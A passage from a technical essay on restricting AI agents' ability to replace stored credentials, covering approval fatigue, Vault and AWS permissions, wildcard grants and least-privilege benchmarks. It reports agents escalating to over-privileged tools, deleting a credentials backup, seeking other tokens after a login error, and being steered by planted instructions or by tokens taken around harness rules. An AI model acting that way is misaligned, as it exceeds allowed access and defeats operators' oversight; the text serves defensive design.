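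A cautious reader could reasonably treat every secret as sensitive and keep agents away from all of them. Another could classify the staging mail password as low-impact if it can't be used to send convincing mail from the company's address. The text supports either reading, so a company can't cite it as permission or as a ban until it has classified the secret.

The agencies say that agents must not modify their own privileges, which rules out automatic approval for any write that widens the agent's own access. They also say that system designers or operators must decide when an action needs a person's approval, so an agent can't exempt a write because it considers the write routine. Like Saltzer and Schroeder, the agencies distrust relying on an old permission check. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation reviews a procurement agent's broad access once, at deployment. An attacker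 later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments.

### What the approval figures show

The usual objection to requiring human approval is that the check is mostly a formality. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

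Neither figure shows that people approve without thinking, because careful and careless reviewers can have the same acceptance rate. If seven prompts in every 100 deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer accepts the other 93. A bored reviewer who refuses seven at random also accepts 93, including about 93% of the bad ones. If fewer than seven in 100 deserve refusal, even a careful reviewer should accept more than 93%, and Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they read some dialogues closely. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the higher rejection rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

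Anthropic has better evidence from a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain that decline, but not why they missed more than 80% at the start. They were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than an engineer looking after a company's passwords. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default.

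People did much better in an experiment with fewer and plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. The prompts described each action in ordinary language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Participants also had more reason to stay alert than Anthropic's testers, because they saw seven bad actions and the testers saw one.

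Another group in Yan's experiment set four standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action, though the comparison isn't fully random because Yan assigned some later recruits directly to this group. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead ran under an "allow" rule. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved the other 133 actions when prompted. The result is therefore better evidence about how people answer prompts after writing rules than about a standing grant for two named entries.

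The content of prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts with too little information contributed to 31. One prompt was for a command to run a setup script, which looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. The reports support both sides of the dispute, because people who got too many prompts turned them off and then lost files. For a credential write, a useful prompt would show the entry, the services that depend on it and whether the old value can still be restored. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether an action can be undone.

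That study also warns that people may repeatedly approve writes out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than growing trust in the agent. If someone at the company approved all 60 writes last month, that is weak evidence that the writes were safe, and it doesn't show that the agent had to make them without waiting for a person.

If people approve most prompts without thought, that is a good reason to remove routine prompts, but not necessarily the prompt for replacing a credential, which may not be routine. Permit.io makes the same complaint about constant prompts, and its answer is to approve file searches and test runs automatically so that people have attention left for dangerous actions. Anthropic recommends automated review for most work but advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

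The stronger argument for a narrow grant is that people who can't get one may bypass approval altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. If a company refuses to pre-approve writes to two named staging entries, an engineer could turn off every prompt to get the work done, which would be much less safe than standing permission for those two writes.

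However, fatigue doesn't justify automatic approval for these 40 writes. They would produce only two prompts a working day, whereas Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts in a session. The company has reason to consider automatic approval because of the slots missed after hours. Those missed slots don't justify skipping human approval when a free slot comes during office hours and someone can answer within the half hour.

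## Limiting what the agent may do to a credential

Two entries are left, the payments key and the mail password, and the company has a plausible reason to let the agent replace them after hours. Full write access to each would give the agent more power than the job needs. In some systems it includes deleting the entry, and it usually lets the agent choose the new value, when to write it and how many times. Under least privilege, the company has to restrict each of these powers separately. The example here is `staging/payments/api-key`, because replacing it involves an outside provider as well as the store.

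Few organisations keep permissions this tight. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a measurement of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Unneeded privileges like these persist because their holders mostly never use them, so nothing draws attention to them.

### Replace, but not read, delete or share

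HashiCorp Vault grants each operation separately. According to HashiCorp's *KV Secrets Engine*, an account needs the "create" capability to write a new entry and the "update" capability to overwrite an existing one. Reading and deleting each have their own capability. An account with only "update" on the payments key can store a new value there, but it can't read the current value, delete the entry or create another.

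Replacing a key doesn't require reading the old one, so the company loses nothing by withholding "read". Withholding "delete" guards against a mistake that agents have already made in tests. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents each received a casual request to tidy a directory of five files. Two were rubbish and one, `.env.old`, was a backup of credentials. Three of the agents deleted the backup.

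AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's secret store, also separates storing a value from sharing a secret. The permission `PutSecretValue` lets an account store a new value, while `PutResourcePolicy` lets it change who may use the secret. AWS classifies the first as Write and the second as Permissions management. But deleting a secret also counts as Write, so a company that grants the whole Write class also allows deletion. If the agent only needs to store new values, the company should grant `PutSecretValue` alone.

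A permission boundary adds a second barrier to the most dangerous operation, changing who has access. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends this kind of boundary, which limits what an account can do even if somebody later edits the account's own permissions. If the boundary doesn't allow `PutResourcePolicy`, an agent that widened its own permissions still couldn't use them to share the payments key.

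### Who chooses the new value

An account with permission to update an entry can store any value in it. Vault can't distinguish a key newly issued by the payment provider from one the agent copied out of a support ticket. So the company can't restrict the value through Vault's permissions alone. It has to give the "update" capability to a fixed program, here called the replacement tool, and allow the agent only to start it.

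The tool requests a new key from the provider, stores it, waits until the payments service has made a test call with it, and then cancels the old key. For the mail password, the tool generates a long random value itself. In both cases the agent receives a short result such as "replaced" or "provider unavailable". The tool should withhold the provider's full error messages because they can include the key that caused the error.

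Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which least privilege applies to an agent: which tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments it supplies, how much output returns to the model, and what authority it gives a sub-agent. The replacement tool takes no arguments, so text planted in a ticket by an outsider can't make it change a different entry or use a different value. The tool's short result keeps the key out of the model's context (the text it reads) and therefore out of transcripts.

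An agent sometimes has to use a credential as well as replace it, for instance to find out why a service rejects a new key. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes placeholders that a program replaces with the secret outside the model's context. The agent writes a placeholder containing the secret's name and the field it needs. A wrapper program called `asm-exec` looks up the value, inserts it into the command and runs the command as a separate process. A hook that runs before each tool call blocks the agent's attempts to fetch the value directly and points it to the wrapper. TRM Labs' broker uses a similar placeholder but inserts the value on the network.

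AWS calls this "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". The identity that runs the wrapper still needs permission to read the secret, so an agent that shares that identity can get the value through any route the hook doesn't cover. A command can also print the password it received. Hooks load when a session starts, so a developer who installs the protection midway has to restart the session for it to work. References are a good way to keep passwords out of logs, but for the payments key, the company does better to have the replacement tool arrange the test call, so that the agent's identity needs no read permission.

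### When, how often and on which version

AWS recommends temporary credentials for each task, lasting 15 to 60 minutes, with a session policy that narrows an account's permissions to what the task requires. The free slots in staging last about half an hour, so 15 minutes should be enough for one replacement. The agent can watch the chat channel all day under an identity that has no access to secrets. When it starts the replacement tool, the company's scheduler issues the tool a 15-minute identity. The short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a copied identity, but it doesn't prevent a bad write during those 15 minutes, so the other limits are still needed.

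The usual rate limits are also too loose for this job. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* recommends limits for the whole server and for each session when agents connect to Vault, to keep requests from overloading the system. Even a limit of one request a second would allow 86,400 writes a day, while the payments key needs only one. Without a tighter limit, an agent stuck in a loop could collect dozens of live keys from the provider. It could also erase the last good value needed for recovery. Vault keeps ten versions of an entry by default, so ten bad writes push that value out, and a limit of one write per working day would stretch those ten writes over two weeks.

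The replacement tool has to do this counting, since the agent might ignore or forget an instruction. A counter is enough for one job a day. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a more ambitious scheme in which an agent's requests for extra authority draw on a budget that refills over time, and repeated requests use up more of it. They present this as a research agenda and leave open how well it works.

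The last limit is on which version of an entry the agent may replace. Vault's check-and-set option lets a program send, along with the new value, the number of the version it expects to replace. If the entry is at another version, Vault rejects the write. In the example in HashiCorp's *patch data*, a change sent with an outdated number fails, but leaving the number out forces the change through. An administrator can make the number compulsory, for one entry or for all of them, by turning on the `cas_required` setting.

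How much this check catches depends on where the tool gets the version number. If the tool looks up the current version just before it writes, the check detects only changes made in the few seconds between the two steps. Using the number the tool saved after its own write the day before lets the check detect any change since then. Suppose the tool left the payments key at version 41, and an engineer then replaced the key by hand after a leak, creating version 42. The tool's next write fails, and a person can find out what happened before anything overwrites the engineer's key. The tool must then cancel the new key it just obtained from the provider, which would otherwise stay active but unused.

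Version numbers don't show every change. OpenBao's *kv v2*, the documentation for an open-source offshoot of Vault, explains that an ordinary deletion leaves the version data in place, and that a program can still write to the deleted entry if it supplies the current version number. So if a colleague deliberately deleted the payments key yesterday, the tool could reactivate the entry today by writing a new key with the version number it had saved. The tool should check for a deletion before asking the provider for a new key.

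### How one broad token undoes narrow settings

HashiCorp's Vault MCP server connects agents to Vault through the Model Context Protocol. The server logs in to Vault with a token, and the token's permissions determine what the server can do. Suppose the company gives the server a token that can write all 400 entries. To compensate, it adds a rule to the agent's harness that lets the agent replace the payments key but requires a person's approval for everything else.

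That rule covers only calls that pass through this harness. If the agent can run shell commands and read the server's configuration, it can take the token and contact Vault directly. A second agent, connected to the same server through a more permissive harness, could also write all 400 entries. HashiCorp also describes how a malicious server can override a trusted server's tool, and how a remote server can alter its tools after someone has approved them. Vault would accept the resulting writes because the token is valid.

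The server's own settings can't make up for this, because one switch, `ENABLE_VAULT_OPERATIONS`, covers creating, editing and removing secrets. A company that turns it on for the daily replacement also allows removal. HashiCorp advises against using a root token, which has unlimited access, or a shared one, and recommends that whoever runs the server create a token with limited permissions. A job started by a timer has no such person, so the company has to issue a token for that job alone. If that token can update only the payments key, a call that bypasses the harness still can't reach any other entry.

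The mistake isn't unique to Vault. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common agent frameworks confuse showing an agent a tool with authorising it to use the tool. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of an agent asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs two read-only tools, but a widely used older kind of GitHub token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. They cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories.

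### What agents do when a stronger tool is available

A broad token would matter less if agents reliably used no more power than they needed. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios has a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three tools have ordinary privileges and three have more than the task requires. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, either through the personnel system or by writing directly to the employee database. The ordinary tools return a temporary error when the agent first calls them. An agent fails if, within five turns, it uses a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

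Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, failed in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The errors caused many of these failures. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool straight away in only five scenarios, but switched to a stronger tool in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably make it choose excessive privilege less often. One small model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of choosing excessive privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In another model, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because the request isn't harmful. The agent has permission to use all six tools, and it does what the user asked. Training aimed at privilege itself worked better, and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to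 27%.

A simpler remedy would be to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this on the same 544 scenarios with eight models, in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They wrote a label for each tool's description that gave its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared runs with the label, with an instruction to follow least privilege, with both, and with neither. As a control, they also ran the scenarios with labels that gave only the tool's response time.

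The privilege labels reduced premature use of stronger tools on every model that had much room to improve, by as much as 19.3 percentage points on Qwen3.5-397B. The response-time labels didn't reduce it on any of them, so the effect came from the information about privilege. But on four of the models, the privilege labels mostly delayed the use of stronger tools rather than preventing it. Qwen3.5-397B would try all three ordinary tools, get an error from each, and then use a stronger one, although any ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. ToolPrivBench's main measure doesn't count these late cases, so Kimi K2.5's failure rate is 18.0% even though the model used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

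The table shows the five larger models with no help, and then with both the labels and the instruction.

| Model | Used a stronger tool at any point: no help | With both | Finished without one: no help | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
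| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Claude had a low completion rate, and it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The company should want this behavior for credential writes, because the payments key can wait a day and an agent that insists on finishing could do more damage than one that stops.

The tools were simulated, the errors were scripted, and Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition once. Their labels also separated ordinary from stronger tools perfectly, which real labels may not. The models are not the newest, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, FORTIS, that covered ten models, including the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and also found substantial excess. The exact rates probably won't carry over to the company's agent, but two lessons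 should. The replacement tool should retry temporary errors itself, so that the agent rarely has a failure to work around. The company should also keep stronger tools out of the agent's reach, since most of these models still used them in a good share of scenarios despite labels and instructions.

Tight permissions could make things worse if a stronger tool is available, because each refusal is another failure that may push the agent to use it. This is a guess, since the experiments used temporary errors rather than refusals, but it fits a case in Anthropic's log where an agent looked for other tokens after a login error. People can also respond badly to refusals by granting too much access. AWS warns against widening an agent's permissions whenever it reports an access error, without first asking whether the agent should have that access.

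### Whether an agent can choose its own permissions

Writing out permissions is tedious, so people may want the agent to propose them. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tested how well models do this. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic terminal tasks. For each task, a model lists which files the agent may read, change or run. Programs then check whether the task can still be completed under those permissions and whether an attack succeeds.

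The models' lists often both left out permissions that the task needed and included sensitive ones that it didn't. With more reasoning time, each model made its own kind of error more consistently. It helped to have the model first list everything the task might need and then look for a reason to keep each item. Attacks then succeeded less often against every model tested, and models that had been too strict completed up to 15.8% more of the sensitive tasks.

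A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For roughly 30 to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2% of Google's, at least two minimal sets were sufficient, and each allowed operations that the other didn't. With the payments key, for example, the company could let the agent update the entry directly, and so choose its value, or let the agent start a tool that also has an account with the payment provider. Neither set of permissions contains the other. A published privilege scale may not settle the choice, since Microsoft's gives the same level to a grant that covers 355 operations and one that covers 11.

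Somebody has to decide which powers the company would rather give the agent, based on the harms it fears. An agent has little information to base that decision on unless a person provides it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on requests with missing details. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, and clues about how much damage an action could do barely made the agents less likely to act.

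AWS suggests instead generating permissions from the log of what an account has used. This works well for finding permissions that nobody needs, but the log also includes anything the agent did that it shouldn't have, and a new agent has no log. Either an agent's proposal or a usage log is a reasonable draft for a person to cut down, but the agent should not be able to put its own proposal into effect.

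### The permission for the payments key

The part of the limits that Vault itself enforces is short. It applies to the replacement tool's account, and the agent's own account has no access to Vault.

```
path "secret/data/staging/payments/api-key" {
  capabilities = ["update"]
}
path "secret/metadata/staging/payments/api-key" {
  capabilities = ["read"]
}
```

The first rule lets the tool store a new value in this entry. The second lets it see the entry's version numbers and whether the latest version is deleted, but not the values. Vault refuses whatever its rules don't allow, so the tool can't read the key, delete it, access another entry or turn off the required version check. The rest of the permission depends on the tool, the scheduler and the payment provider.

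| Line | What the permission allows | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | `staging/payments/api-key`, by its full name | A write to the live payments key |
| Agent | Start the replacement tool, with no arguments | Planted text that changes the target or the value |
| Operation in the store | Update only | Reading, deleting or sharing the key |
| Operation at the provider | Issue and cancel keys in the test account only | A new key for real payments |
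| Value | The provider generates it, and the tool stores it without showing it to the model | A key that an outsider knows, or a copy in a transcript |
| Time | An identity that the scheduler issues for one run and that expires after 15 minutes | Later use of a stolen identity |
| Rate | One replacement per working day; a person must approve any other | Loops, piles of spare keys and the loss of the last good version |
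| Version | Only if the entry is at the version the tool left last time, and nobody has deleted it | Overwriting or reviving a key that a colleague has dealt with |
| Failure | Retry temporary errors up to three times, cancel any unused new key, then stop and tell the engineer on call | An agent that looks for another way |

The agent's access may be hardest to limit at the provider that issues the credential. Vault can restrict an account to a single entry, but a small payment provider may offer only one kind of administrative login, which can issue keys for both test and live payments. In that case, the company should open a separate account for testing or leave replacing the key to a person.

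Even with every restriction in place, the agent still decides when to start the tool. It relies on messages in a chat channel, and anyone who can post there could write that staging is free when it isn't. The agent would then start the tool and ruin a test run, at most once a day. A fault in the tool could do the same damage every working day until somebody noticed. But the agent could no longer install a key chosen by an outsider, open the other 399 entries or let anyone else read this one.

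## Naming each permitted entry and refusing wildcards

The permission for the payments key names a single entry. The agent must also replace the mail password, so the company gives a second account the same two Vault rules, with `staging/mail/smtp-password` in place of `staging/payments/api-key`. One rule for `staging/*` would cover both entries, but the asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any text, so the rule would also match every other name that begins with `staging/`.

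A wildcard pattern is shorter than a list of names, but nobody knows which entries it will cover next month. The store checks the pattern against each name when a request arrives, so the pattern also covers matching entries that people create after the review. Until somebody edits it, a list covers only the names that a reviewer read.

### What one asterisk lets in

The wildcard `staging/*` covers 45 entries, and the agent needs two. If the reviewer checks all 45 and finds only test credentials that the company could easily replace, approving the wildcard is defensible at that time.

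Next month the release team tests a new way of publishing the company's software. It stores its release-signing key, which it uses to mark each release as genuine, as `staging/release/signing-key`. The agent's account can write that entry as soon as it exists, although nobody has edited the grant or received a request. The reviewer may never hear about the new key. A careless write could stop the next release. If an outsider steered the agent and chose the value, the team might sign its software with a key that the outsider also holds.

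With two named entries, Vault would refuse the write. Even an agent that needed the signing key would fail, and someone would have to decide whether to add that key to the permitted entries.

Under the pattern, whoever names an entry decides whether an agent may overwrite it. The release team chose `staging/` because it was running a rehearsal, and had no reason to know that the prefix also let an agent overwrite the entry at night. The team may have been wrong to put an important key there, and strict naming rules would help, but only if everyone who can create an entry knows about the grant and remembers it.

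A list also has a limit, because it specifies the entries' names but not their contents. If a colleague stores the live payments key in `staging/payments/api-key`, the agent is allowed to replace it.

### Naming a tool does not name an entry

An approval can look specific because it names a tool, even if it names no entry. HashiCorp's *MCP server tools* lists the tools its server offers agents, including `create_secret`, `read_secret` and `delete_secret`. In HashiCorp's *Example prompt*, the model stores a database username by filling in all four arguments of the request: the area of Vault, the path of the entry, the key within it and the value. Approving the tool therefore lets the model write any value at any path that the server's token can reach, which may be the whole store.

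Claude Code's allow rules can't narrow this. A rule for a tool on an outside server can name the server and the tool. But Anthropic says Claude Code skips any such rule in a settings file if it has parentheses, where the arguments would go. Claude Code does accept an asterisk in the tool's name after the name of a particular server. If the company had called its server "vault", the rule `mcp__vault__*` would approve every tool on it, including deletion and any tool HashiCorp added in an update.

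A rule for a shell command can name an entry because it matches the command's text. Suppose the company had a script called `replace-key`. The rule `Bash(replace-key staging/payments/api-key)` would approve one exact command, while `Bash(replace-key *)` would approve the script for any entry. People may save the broader kind without meaning to. In Anthropic's example prompt for `npm test`, the "don't ask again" option covers `npm test *`. Saving the exact command avoids this, but a saved command can itself contain a secret, as in the files Apiiro found.

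An asterisk in the middle of a command is even harder to judge. Anthropic points out that the asterisk in `Bash(git * main)` can stand for any git subcommand and any option before it, including an option that makes git run another program. This is easy to miss because the rule looks as if it concerns one branch of a project.

The replacement tool described earlier avoids the problem because it takes no arguments. If the company makes one tool for each entry and writes the entry's name into the tool's code, approving a tool approves only that entry. The code is then part of the list, so changing the name needs the same review as changing the grant.

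### AWS's rule for standing grants

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a "persistent trust grant", in which a reviewer approves an operation pattern once and later matching operations go ahead. By default, AWS wants one person to approve even a low-risk write, and it treats the grant as an exception for routine operations.

Under AWS's rule, each grant must apply to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and people must be able to audit and revoke it. Higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for grants or require a person to reconfirm the grant at set intervals. AWS also tells companies not to issue wildcard trust grants, because these grants "effectively remove human oversight from an entire class of operations".

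The reason is sound, because people can judge a grant only by what they can see when they approve it. Someone asked to approve replacing the payments key and the mail password can find out which services use them, who holds copies and whether staging shares an account with the live website. If the request is to "write any secret", the approver has no particular write to examine, and nobody examines the later writes either.

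However, AWS's wording could allow `staging/*`. AWS defines a wildcard trust grant as approval of all future operations of a given type "with no parameter scoping". A grant to write any secret whose name begins with `staging/` does limit a parameter, and might even count as tied to a "parameter shape". A company that wants to refuse such grants therefore needs a stricter rule than AWS's.

Wildcards should be refused for credentials. AWS's reason applies fully to the signing key, because nobody reviewed that write when approving `staging/*` and nobody will review it later. A pattern could be a sensible compromise for something less dangerous, such as letting an agent restart any test server.

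### Zscaler's allowlist and Claude Code's auto mode

Zscaler, a network security company, requires an allowlist of write tools for its agent server but lets people fill it with patterns. According to Zscaler's *Write Operations*, the server is read-only until whoever runs it turns on writing and supplies the list. If they turn on writing but forget the list, the server denies by default and offers no write tools.

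The list accepts wildcards such as `zpa_*`, which covers every write tool for one Zscaler product, and `*_create_*`, which covers every tool that creates something in any product. In Zscaler's sample start-up message, two patterns allow 8 write tools and leave 85 blocked. If an update added a tool whose name matched one of the patterns, the same setting would presumably allow it too. Zscaler recommends the narrowest possible list for automated jobs, and its example is the full name of a single tool.

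Even then, the list names only tools, not the things they change. Zscaler comes closer to naming a target for deletions. When an agent asks to delete something, the server returns a confirmation token that works once, only for that deletion, and expires after five minutes. But the agent sends the token back itself, so no person has to review the deletion first.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, keeps users' saved rules except some of the broadest. Such broad rules are common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands. It found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which it considers practically equivalent because a Python program can do almost anything.

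When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code drops permission rules that let arbitrary code run, including blanket shell access, wildcards after an interpreter's name, and commands that run a package manager's scripts. If those rules stayed active, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Claude Code keeps narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` and, according to Anthropic, restores the broad ones when the user leaves auto mode.

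This protects credentials less than one might hope. The classifier blocks writes to a secret manager by default, but Claude Code generally applies a matching allow rule before the action reaches the classifier. The published list of dropped rules mostly covers running code and doesn't include rules for outside tools that write secrets. A rule that approves all uses of `create_secret` therefore seems to remain in force, which would let writes to any entry skip the classifier. Anthropic concedes that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete". Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same weakness in lists of forbidden things.

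The classifier is stricter about permission that a user gives in conversation. If it has blocked an agent from overwriting a branch's history with a force-push, the user can't lift the block by saying "you can force-push" without naming the branch. A company could apply the same standard to credentials by not counting "you can update the staging secrets" as approval.

Agents can also make up their own patterns. In one case from Anthropic's log of misbehaviour, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match branch names and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local copies. The agent's tools should therefore accept only a single exact name, so that the agent cannot send a pattern.

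### How Vault, AWS and Kubernetes match names

Whoever writes the grant has to know how the company's store interprets it, because small differences in punctuation can change which entries the grant covers. The table applies rules from three systems to the payments key.

| System and rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Vault: `secret/data/staging/payments/api-key` | The payments key only |
| Vault: `secret/data/staging/payments/api-key*` | Also `api-key-live`, `api-keys/old` and anything else that begins the same way |
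| Vault: `secret/data/staging/*` | All 45 staging entries, and the signing key from next month |
| Vault: `secret/data/+/payments/api-key` | Also the live key, if its entry is `live/payments/api-key` |
| AWS: the secret's name, then `-??????` | The payments key only, or a later secret with exactly the same name |
| AWS: the secret's name, then `-*` | Also `api-key-backup` |
| Kubernetes: one name under `resourceNames` | That object only, though the limit doesn't work for creating objects |
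| Kubernetes: nothing under `resourceNames` | Every object of that kind in the area where the rule applies |

In Vault, a rule without a wildcard matches only one path. In the example from HashiCorp's *Policies*, a rule for `secret/foo` covers neither `secret/food` nor `secret/foo/bar`. An asterisk matches everything that begins with the text before it, at any depth. A plus sign stands for one whole level of the path.

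HashiCorp's *Usage of Glob and Wildcard in Vault Policies* adds that an asterisk may appear only at the end of a path, and that a plus sign works as a wildcard only when it stands alone between slashes. A rule written as `staging/*/api-key` to cover only API keys would therefore be invalid. Replacing the asterisk with a plus sign would make it valid, but it would still cover API keys that nobody had created yet.

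If several Vault rules match a request, the most specific one applies, so the company could allow `staging/*` and add an exact rule that denies the signing key. But somebody would have to remember to add a similar rule for every new sensitive entry.

The same order of precedence can also make a careful list ineffective. If one policy on the replacement tool's account names the payments key and another allows `staging/*`, Vault applies the exact rule to the payments key and the pattern to everything else in staging. A reviewer therefore has to read every policy on the account, including Vault's default policy, which administrators can edit and which applies to all tokens unless somebody excludes it.

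AWS Secrets Manager identifies each secret by an Amazon Resource Name (ARN), which ends with the secret's name, a hyphen and six random characters. If someone deletes a secret and creates another with the same name, the new one has a different ARN, so people with access to the old one don't automatically get access to the new one. Vault paths don't provide this protection, because a rule for a path applies to whatever the path holds.

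Nobody can know the six random characters after the hyphen before the secret exists, so people often put a wildcard in their place. An asterisk is too loose because it can also stand for `backup-` plus six characters, which would match a different secret. AWS's *Identity-based policies* recommends six question marks. Each stands for exactly one character, so they can't match a secret with a different name. But with this pattern, the account automatically regains access if somebody deletes and recreates the secret.

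The question marks serve the purpose of the rule against wildcards, even though they are a pattern, because they match no name that the reviewer hasn't read. The payments key already exists, so the company should still use the real characters for it. If somebody recreated the secret, the next write would fail and a person would find out why.

The company should be wary of copying sample policies. One AWS sample that lets an account create a secret puts an asterisk directly after the secret's name. For `staging/payments/api-key`, that would also let the account create `staging/payments/api-key-live`.

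Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, can store credentials in objects called secrets. Its permission rules can list objects by exact name but not by pattern. But Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that this list can't limit requests to create an object, because the new object's name may not be available when Kubernetes checks the permission. The list also can't limit requests to delete a whole collection. An account that may create secrets can therefore create them under any name in the area its rule covers. To restrict an agent to the listed secrets, a company would have a person create them and give the agent's tool only the right to update them by name.

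Searching the rules for asterisks won't find every wildcard. In Kubernetes, an empty list of names allows every object. If an account's policy contains an incomplete ARN, AWS fills the missing fields with asterisks, so `arn:aws:sqs`, which names only a message-queue service, covers all of that service's resources.

An asterisk can also be harmless. Datadog's *Secrets Manager with vulnerable policy*, an automated check of configuration files, flags an asterisk in the fields for who has access and what they may do, but its example of a safe policy has one in the resource field. That policy is attached to a single secret, so the asterisk covers only that secret. In a policy for the agent's account, it would cover every secret. A reviewer therefore has to work out which entries each rule covers now and what would make it cover a new one.

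### Whether a list goes out of date

Engineers who dislike lists often object that they go out of date. If the company renames the mail password's entry but forgets to update the list, the agent's next write fails and the password isn't replaced. The engineer on call learns of the failure and may be tempted to grant `staging/*` to stop the errors.

An entry that stays on the list too long is more worrying because no failure reveals it. The company decided that the secret store should rotate the database password automatically. If `staging/payments/db-password` had stayed on the agent's list, the agent would have kept an unused permission. AWS's advice to confirm riskier grants at intervals would help, and rereading two names takes a minute. A wildcard pattern would also have left the agent able to write the password, and the reviewer would have had no separate entry to remove.

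### Long lists and generated lists

The list's length matters little when it has two entries. If the agent had to replace 150, a reviewer would probably stop reading long before the end, and approving the list would become a formality, much like approving the fiftieth prompt.

The usual solution is to keep the names in a file that people review and have a program generate the store's rules from it. In a discussion on the site of Gruntwork, which sells infrastructure code, an engineer does this with Terraform, a tool that configures systems from text files. The engineer lists the secrets' names in a variable, and Terraform looks up the full ARN of each. The lookup can fail if a name ends in a hyphen followed by exactly six characters, such as `api-secret`, because that ending looks like AWS's random suffix.

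After the first review, people need to check only changes to the file. Anyone who wants the agent to write the signing key has to propose a new line, which a reviewer sees by itself. Claude Code's permission rules can work the same way, since a team can keep its settings file under version control.

A generated list is a real list only if the program builds it from names that people approved. If the program instead searches the store each night and lists everything under `staging/`, the signing key will be on the list by morning. That list gives every name in full, but it has the same effect as a wildcard, delayed by a few hours.

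A long list, say 150 entries, can also be a sign that the company hasn't asked whether each credential has to exist and whether the store could replace it. A wildcard such as `staging/*` hides how many credentials the company never checked this way.

### Entries that do not exist yet

A list can name some future entries. In Vault, a rule can give an entry's path before anyone creates it, and the six question marks do the same in AWS. This is harder when software makes up the name. A GitHub user, ejether (2020), complained about this in Kubernetes, where the running copies of a program get generated names, so a rule that accepts only exact names can't match them.

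The company would have the same problem if it wanted the agent to set up a temporary copy of staging, with its own database password, for every proposed software change. It could respond in three ways.

One option is to separate creating an entry from filling it. AWS recommends that an administrator create the secret and a different account write its value, ideally one generated only by automation. The administrator's decision to create the entry and add it to the grant then counts as the review. This keeps the list of permitted entries accurate and works well for entries that appear once a month. It would work poorly for temporary copies that appear several times a night, because each would have to wait for a person.

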